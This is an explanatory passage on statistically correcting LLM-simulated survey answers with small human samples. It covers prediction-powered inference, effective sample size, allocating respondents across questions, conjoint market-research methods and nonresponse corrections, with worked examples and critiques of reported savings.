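Suppose a city wants to know what share of its residents would accept a congestion charge. It simulates the answers of 10,000 residents, and 62% agree. It then asks 100 randomly chosen residents, and 50% agree. In the simulated answers for those same 100 people, 60% agree, so the simulation overstated their support by 10 points. Subtracting 10 points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 52%.

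The same calculation can start from the human answers:

estimate = ȳ + λ(F − f̄)

Here ȳ is the average human answer in the small sample (50%), f̄ is the average simulated answer for the same people (60%), and F is the average simulated answer for the large group (62%). The weight λ sets how much the simulated answers affect the estimate. At λ = 1 the estimate is 52%, and at λ = 0 it is the human average of 50%.

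This form shows why the simulation adds no bias. If the 100 residents are a random sample of the city, f̄ and F estimate the same quantity, so their difference averages to zero over repeated samples, however inaccurate the simulated answers are.

The argument depends on how the city chose the people. As Hullman and colleagues explain, the small sample and the large simulated group must come from the same population, or the researcher must know how to reweight one to match the other. The model also must not have learned from the human answers used for the correction, or its errors on them will be misleadingly small. Even when these conditions hold, the estimate is right only on average and can be wrong in any single sample.

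A Bayesian prior, by contrast, makes the estimate more precise but introduces some of the simulation's bias (the "prior error" in the bandit analysis). In the bus-lane example, a prior worth 20 people reduced the typical error of a 50-person survey from about 7 points to just under 6 when the simulation was more accurate, but raised it to about 10 when the simulation was less accurate. With prediction-powered inference, the typical error would be about 6.5 points in both cases, assuming a correlation of 0.35 between real and simulated answers.

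### How much precision it adds

Let σ_y and σ_f be the standard deviations of the real and simulated answers, r the correlation between them across people, and n the number of people who gave real answers. If simulated answers are unlimited, F has no random error, and the variance of the estimate is

(σ_y² − 2λrσ_yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

This is smallest when λ = rσ_y/σ_f, where it equals σ_y²(1 − r²)/n. A purely human survey would need n/(1 − r²) people to be as precise, so

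effective sample size = n / (1 − r²)

| Correlation r | 100 people count as |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 104 |
| 0.35 | 114 |
| 0.50 | 133 |
| 0.70 | 196 |
| 0.90 | 526 |

The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so weakly correlated simulations help very little. The digital twins in the Columbia study correlated with their originals at about 0.20, which would add only 4% to the effective sample size. The correlation also has to hold across people answering the same question. A model may correctly predict that most people prefer cheap trains to expensive ones, or rank 57 products well, and still fail to predict which people will disagree with the majority.

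The weight given to the simulated answers also affects precision. If r is 0.35 in the congestion example, the best weight is about 0.36, which gives an estimate of 50.7% with a standard error of 4.7 points. Full weight gives an estimate of 52% with a standard error of 5.6 points, which is less precise than using the human answers alone (5.0 points). When real and simulated answers have equal variance, full weight improves precision only if r is above 0.5.

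### Gains in real studies

Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. The formula assumes an unlimited number of simulated answers. With N simulated answers and n human ones, r² becomes r²N/(N + n), so this result implies a correlation of about 0.35. At that correlation, even unlimited simulated decisions would have raised the total only to about 11,420.

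Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found gains of 1% to 14% on three questions from two US surveys. One question asked what people had eaten in the past day, and the researchers converted the answers into calories. The other two asked whether people lived better than their parents had at the same age, and whether Supreme Court justices kept their politics out of major decisions. The researchers simulated answers with four small or older models, using demographics, personas based on past answers, or one of two kinds of fine-tuning. Each correction used 100 human answers.

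Averaged over the three questions, the uncorrected estimates were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correcting them with the best weight reduced the error to between 2.8% and 5.4%. Most of this improvement came from the 100 people's answers, because the weight on the simulation averaged only 0.05 to 0.3. The gains in precision imply that the human answers alone would have been nearly as accurate.

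The 14% gain came from using personas based on past answers on the diet question, and again implies a correlation of about 0.35. On the Supreme Court question, two methods gained only 1%. A gain that small may be due to chance, since the squared correlation across 100 pairs of unrelated answers averages about 0.01. At full weight, every method lost precision, and the 100 human answers became only as informative as 27 to 86 human answers alone.

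A correction for the whole population can also worsen the estimate for one group. On the diet question, correcting a fine-tuned model reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but increased it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. The correction moved everyone's answers by an amount that suited the overall average. A researcher who needs a figure for women has to correct it using only women's answers, which leaves a smaller human sample.

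Better models should increase these gains, but people's inconsistency sets a limit. People repeat a conjoint choice only about 77% of the time. If their errors are independent and the options are equally popular, even predictions that matched everyone's real preference would have a correlation of about 0.73 with their recorded choices. The effective sample size would then be 2.2 times the human sample size, so the model could replace about 54% of respondents.

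### Fine-tuning or correction

Human answers can also improve the model through fine-tuning, but the same answers can't then be used for correction. Krsteski and colleagues tested five ways of dividing 1,000 human answers to the diet question between the two uses. The error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using 800 for fine-tuning produced the largest gain in efficiency, but that gain was very uncertain and the error was higher. They recommend keeping most of the answers for correction.

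The formula for effective sample size suggests an even more cautious rule. If a share s of the budget goes to fine-tuning, the remaining answers give an estimate as precise as the full budget would only if the squared correlation, r², is at least s. Using 20% for fine-tuning requires a correlation of at least 0.45, and using 80% requires 0.89. In the main diet test, the model fine-tuned on earlier answers gained 2.8%, which implies a correlation of only about 0.17. The researchers tried no share below 10%, so the experiment can't show whether skipping fine-tuning would have been better still.

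Fine-tuning makes more sense when the training data cost nothing extra, as with answers from earlier rounds of the same survey. Krsteski and colleagues also recommend it when the goal is a model that can answer follow-up questions, because correction fixes only the final average and leaves each simulated answer as biased as before.

### Which questions need people most

A company with many questions must also decide how many people should answer each one. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, base this decision on the variance that remains after the best possible use of the simulation. They call it rectification difficulty. For an average with unlimited simulated answers, it is

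A = σ_y²(1 − r²)

The total squared error is smallest when the number of people who answer each question is proportional to √(wA/c), where w is the question's importance and c is the cost of an answer. Without a language model, the plain variance σ_y² replaces A, which gives the rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934.

The model's accuracy is a poor guide, as three yes-or-no questions show. On the first, 90% of people say yes and the model always says yes. People are evenly divided on the other two, and the model is right 80% of the time on one and 50% on the other. The last column shows how the square-root rule splits 1,000 human answers among the three questions.

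| Question | Accuracy | Correlation | Difficulty A | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone agrees | 90% | none | 0.09 | 250 |
| Divided, model informative | 80% | 0.6 | 0.16 | 333 |
| Divided, model guessing | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 417 |

The model is most accurate on the first question, but its answers there are useless for the correction because they are the same for everyone. That question needs few human respondents only because people rarely disagree on it. On a rating scale, a model can be wrong every time and still be useful for the correction. If it rates every product exactly one point lower than each customer does, a handful of human answers would correct it perfectly.

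For a new survey, nobody knows the difficulty of a question in advance. Ye and Yoganarasimhan therefore trained a second model to predict difficulty from a question's wording and answer options, using past questions that had both human and simulated answers. A wrong prediction assigns human respondents to the wrong questions but does not bias the results.

They tested this on 68 questions from Twin-2K-500, the survey behind the persona library, and 133 from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a large US political survey. Compared with dividing people equally among the questions and using only their answers, the full method cut the average squared error by 11.4% on Twin-2K-500 and 10.5% on the election study. Knowing the true difficulties would have cut it by 14.5% and 17.1%, respectively. The best weight on the simulation was zero for 26 of the 68 Twin-2K-500 questions and 40 of the 133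 election questions.

Most of the improvement came from reassigning people between questions. When every question got the same number of people, correction reduced the error by only 3.6% in the first survey and 1.5% in the second. Since the simulation removed so little variance overall, the difficulty of most questions must have been close to the variance of people's answers. A company could probably get much of the benefit without simulated respondents, by predicting which questions divide people most and allocating people with Neyman's rule.

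### Much larger savings in conjoint surveys

A method for conjoint surveys published in *Marketing Science* reportedly reduces the human data needed by 25% to 80%. At 80%, 50 human choices plus simulated ones were as accurate as about 250 human choices alone. On the same scale, the 14% gain in the diet survey is a reduction of only 12%.

The method, from *Large Language Models for Market Research*, has two steps:

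1. People and a language model choose between the same options. The researcher fits a model that predicts a person's choice from the options' attributes and the language model's choice.
2. The language model chooses in many more tasks. The researcher replaces each of its choices with the predicted probabilities of a person's choice, then fits a logit model to them.

For example, the first step might show that when the language model picks a vaccine made in China, people pick it only 35% of the time. The second step then counts each time the model picks that vaccine as 0.35 of a choice for it.

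The researchers, who had funding from OpenAI, tested the method on the COVID-19 vaccine survey used in the bandit experiments and on a survey about sports cars. They added 1,000 simulated choices to the vaccine data and 500 to the car data. The table shows the range of savings across ten combinations of GPT model and prompting or training method. The advertised savings of 25% to 80% are the vaccine results for the best combination, a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

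| Human choices | Saving, vaccines | Saving, sports cars |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% to 80% | 47% to 60% |
| 100 | 43% to 58% | 25% to 38% |
| 150 | 28% to 50% | 18% to 40% |
| 200 | −4% to 25% | 5% to 20% |

The correction matters because adding 1,000 uncorrected choices from the standard GPT-4o to 50 human choices about vaccines increased the average error in the weights by 10 to 17 percentage points.

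But information in the simulated choices can't explain savings of 72% to 80%. By the earlier calculation, a model that perfectly predicted everyone's real preference could replace about 54% of respondents, or 61% at the highest consistency in any of the repeated conjoint experiments. The vaccine prompts contained nothing about the respondent and instructed GPT to act like "a random person".

More likely, the human-only baseline performs very poorly in tiny samples. Fifty vaccine choices come from only ten people, and the logit model must estimate 11 weights from them. If people happen to choose the more effective vaccine nearly every time, the estimated weight on efficacy can become enormous. The method's first step uses a small neural network, which probably smooths out such extremes. The number of surveyed people that Agentic-Priors was worth also partly reflected a similar weakness in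 the method it was compared with.

The results support this explanation. The savings shrink quickly as the human sample grows. With 50 human choices, they are nearly the same for all ten combinations, even though the simulated choices differed greatly in quality. Used alone, some sets of simulated choices gave weights 9 points more accurate than the human sample did, and others 22 points less accurate. On the same vaccine data with 200 human choices, prediction-powered inference did slightly worse than using no simulation, even with an adjustable weight. With 50 choices, its estimates broke down completely.

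The paper's main comparison leaves out both the same two-step method without the simulated choices and a logit model with a mild prior that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. If either did as well with 50 human choices, the language model would be unnecessary.

The two-step method also offers less protection than prediction-powered inference. Its estimates are reliable only if the first step describes people's choices correctly, and a researcher can hardly check this with 50 choices.

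*Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers and a fourth author, removes this weakness. Its method predicts people's answers from anything the language model produces, including its written reasoning, then corrects the predictions using people whose answers were not used to fit them. The model's output only has to help predict people's answers. In one test on retail prices, digital twins bought products 30% of the time and real people 44% of the time, but the twins' answers still helped predict who would buy. If the researcher chooses at random whom to ask, the method is never less precise in large samples than using human answers alone.

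Lu and colleagues trace the gain to three sources. Simulation enlarges the sample, the model's output may make complicated patterns in the attributes easier to learn, and that output may contain information that the attributes lack. On the vaccine data, they report needing over 75% fewer human answers, although the language model predicted only 54% of choices correctly and had no information beyond the attributes.

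Their large-sample theory can't explain a saving that big. If the language model adds no information beyond the attributes, the gain depends on how badly the logit model fits. Suppose its predicted probabilities are typically off by 10 points where the true probability is 70%. The squared misfit is 0.01, while the random variation in people's choices is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the effective sample size rises by at most about 5%. A 75% saving would require a squared misfit three times as large as the random variation. As with the first method, most of the saving must come from better performance in small samples.

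### How many people a model is worth

Researchers who have no human answers to the new question can still avoid claiming too much precision. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes limiting the number of simulated answers so that the confidence interval is wide enough to be reliable. For yes-or-no questions, this limit is also an estimate of how many real people the model can stand in for.

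Suppose the true share is 50% and a model's answers average 60%. A standard 95% interval based on 25 simulated answers would contain the true share about 83% of the time. With 100 answers, this falls to just under half, and with 1,000 it is close to zero, because more answers narrow the interval but don't remove the bias.

This number measures something different from the effective sample size in prediction-powered inference. A model that estimates every national percentage to within a point, but can't predict how individuals differ, would on its own be as accurate as a survey of thousands of people. It would add almost nothing to a human survey through prediction-powered inference, but would be far more useful as a prior.

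### Trust, correct or walk away

Real surveys rarely meet the assumption of a random sample, because many people invited do not reply. Suppose 52% of residents support the congestion charge but opponents are twice as likely to answer. Only 35% of replies would then be in favour, and the standard correction would carry this error into the final estimate.

Tigre and Souto therefore propose three possible verdicts on a simulated panel, reached separately for each customer group that matters to the decision.

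| Verdict | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Trust | Human answers to the target question, kept apart from any fitting, that agree with the simulated ones |
| Correct | Human answers, a full list of the people invited and a record of who replied. Known facts must explain who replied, and everyone must have had some chance of replying |
| Walk away | The simulation fails the checks and the data do not allow a correction |

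Before reaching a verdict, the company checks whether its customers resemble the simulated people, whether simulated and real answers agree for similar people, and whether different language models give similar results. A panel can be ruled out if it fails these checks, but passing them is not enough to trust it without human answers. Each verdict applies only to one kind of question, population, prompt and model version at one point in time.

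The correction combines a prediction for everyone invited with the errors observed among those who replied:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [ m_i + (R_i/e_i)(y_i − m_i) ]

Here N is the number of people invited, and m_i is the predicted answer of person i, based on their profile and simulated answer. R_i is 1 if the person replied and 0 if not, e_i is the estimated probability of a reply, and y_i is the real answer. The error for someone with a 25% chance of replying counts four times, once for that person and three times for similar people who didn't reply.

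In Tigre and Souto's simulations, the bias stayed below 0.03 if either the predictions or the reply probabilities came from a correct model. But when the model of reply probabilities was wrong, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. When people's decision to reply depended on the answer itself, as in the congestion example, the bias rose to about 0.23 and the intervals almost never contained the true value.

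The rules leave simulation a fairly narrow role. A company can trust a simulated panel only after asking people the target question, and Hullman and colleagues note that a sample large enough to measure the model's bias may already be large enough to answer the question. Correction also needs records that many datasets lack. Tigre and Souto used Twin-2K-500 and American National Election Studies data, which didn't record who had been invited but hadn't replied, so they could test their correction on these datasets only by hiding some of the answers themselves.
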